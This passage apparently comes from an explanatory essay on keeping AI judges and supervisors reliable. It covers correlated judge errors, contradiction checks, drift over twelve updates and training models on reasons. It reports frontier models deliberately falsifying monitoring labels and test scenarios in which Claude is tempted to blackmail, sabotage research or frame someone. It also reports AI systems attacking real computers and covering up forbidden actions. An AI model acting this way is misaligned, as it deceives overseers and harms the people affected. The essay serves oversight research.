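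Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because three accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found shared errors. It compared 130 models, and their mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even across developers. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Its results don't show whether the cause is similar training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions.

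AI systems may also deliberately supply false labels, which is a failure of loyalty. Anthropic has documented this in a case study of frontier models falsifying labels for AI monitoring.

An operator can find some errors without labels by looking for contradictions in a judge's verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a response broke a certain rule, first with that rule alone and then with the whole rulebook. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a reply encouraging a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin violated the rule on regulated advice. Given the full rulebook, which included that rule, it found no violation, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The judges were almost always more lenient with the full rulebook, and contradictions became more common as the rulebook grew. This check is easy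 to run, but the HAWK judge would pass it by approving HAWK both times.

### Twelve updates in a row

Without outside labels, small losses can build up over successive updates. Consider the share of the original, human-checked verdicts that a supervisor would still give on cases whose right answer hasn't changed. If each of twelve updates keeps 98% of the previous share, about 78% remains (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). Comparing each version only with its predecessor would miss this decline, because the two agree closely every time. Clymer's iterated handoff relies on small steps, but these don't prevent the losses from building up.

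The 78% assumes that every update loses the same proportion, that the losses fall on unrelated cases, and that nothing restores a lost verdict.

| Assumption | Fidelity after twelve updates |
|---|---|
| Each update loses 2% of what remains | 78% |
| Each update flips a random 2% of approve-or-reject verdicts, so some flip back | 81% |
| Every update affects the same 2% of cases | 98% |
| As in the first row, but an outside check after every third update restores half of what is missing | 95% |

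Sangfor's guardrail did much better than the first row, losing very little on earlier threats over six updates. But Sangfor's staff confirmed every new threat themselves, so the guardrail's record supports using outside labels and provides little evidence about a chain without them. Such a chain could also drift in one direction. For example, if each version learned from verdicts its predecessor gave with a long rulebook, the leniency that Liao and colleagues found could pass from version to version.

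Even a small outside check would reveal a cumulative loss this large. In a random sample of 100 of the original human-checked cases, an operator would expect two changed verdicts after one update, which is easy to dismiss, but about 22 after twelve. The operator has to use the original answers, because labels from the eleventh version would hide most of the loss. The sample covers only old cases, so the operator still needs fresh labels for new ones.

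### When people have not settled the answer

Nobody at the company whose purchasing agents bluff has decided how much bluffing to allow. Having reviewers judge more randomly chosen cases would only collect their first reactions, and averaging those would produce a policy that nobody chose.

Wei Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that human judgment may be no more reliable than a machine's in new conditions. Machine learning systems often fail under distribution shift, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. *Human safety problem* quotes him as saying that people are safe only in the sense that they have passed tests on a very narrow range of inputs. He has given the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. A player might ask whether it is all right to switch the game off, or to save it and never resume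 it. Leaving it running isn't a safe default either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

One commenter took the opposite view, that gut instincts guard against the dangers of reflection, since people can instinctively reject mass killing even when a grand theory supports it. Wei Dai replied that those instincts also come from a narrow set of experiences, though he later suggested that instinct and reflection could check each other.

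His argument is weaker for the bluffing agents than for the game. People have bargained for thousands of years and have firm views about lying, so the managers can draw on those views. But software can bluff thousands of times an hour without anyone noticing, which is new.

Wei Dai also worries that well-meaning AI systems could unintentionally corrupt human values. If the judge allows bluffing for a year, the managers may come to see it as normal, and their labels will partly repeat the judge's. The company can reduce this risk by asking people for their views before they see any verdicts. It should also leave these cases out of the judge's accuracy score until someone accountable sets a policy, because they have no right answer before then.

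### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A supervisor might need fewer new labels if it learned why past verdicts were right. Developers have tested this idea on models' conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, then compared several kinds of extra training.

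| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, although it used one twenty-eighth as much text and looked much less like the test. It also produced the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

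The same experiments include an example of unreliable labels. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing the test-like examples with a preference model, a kind of reward model, that they had used to train Claude. This worked even worse than the 15% in the table. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like when an AI acts as an agent, which was a new setting for it. Claude's own rewriting worked well, but Claude had a text written by people to follow, and the researchers had tests to check whether the rewriting helped.

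The same examples can fit different reasons, and the reasons a model learns affect how it handles new cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining the values they were meant to have, then fine-tuned them on examples. In one experiment, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, two models learned identical preferences about cheese. The model whose documents attributed these preferences to pro-American values went on to favour pro-American policies, while the one whose documents attributed them to affordability came to prefer accessible art and fashion. In the main safety test, this method reduced misbehaviour from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. The researchers had not tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

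Training may transfer broadly without explicit reasons. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and humility about what the model knows. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved results in other fields. Nobody had directly compared this approach with Anthropic's.

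However, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). His remark came seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results but is compatible with them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like cases did not improve the broader audits, and they ran most of their experiments on older models with a limited set of tests. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Teaching reasons seems to transfer further than teaching cases alone, but not reliably enough for an operator to stop checking new cases.

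All these studies measured how models behave, and judging other systems' work may be different. A judge that had learned why the company restricts signature schemes might handle a scheme that its rules don't mention, but it would still have no information about the July attack. Researchers could test directly whether learning the reasons helps a supervisor by training two copies on the same past verdicts, giving only one copy the reasons, and comparing both on later cases that people had labelled independently.
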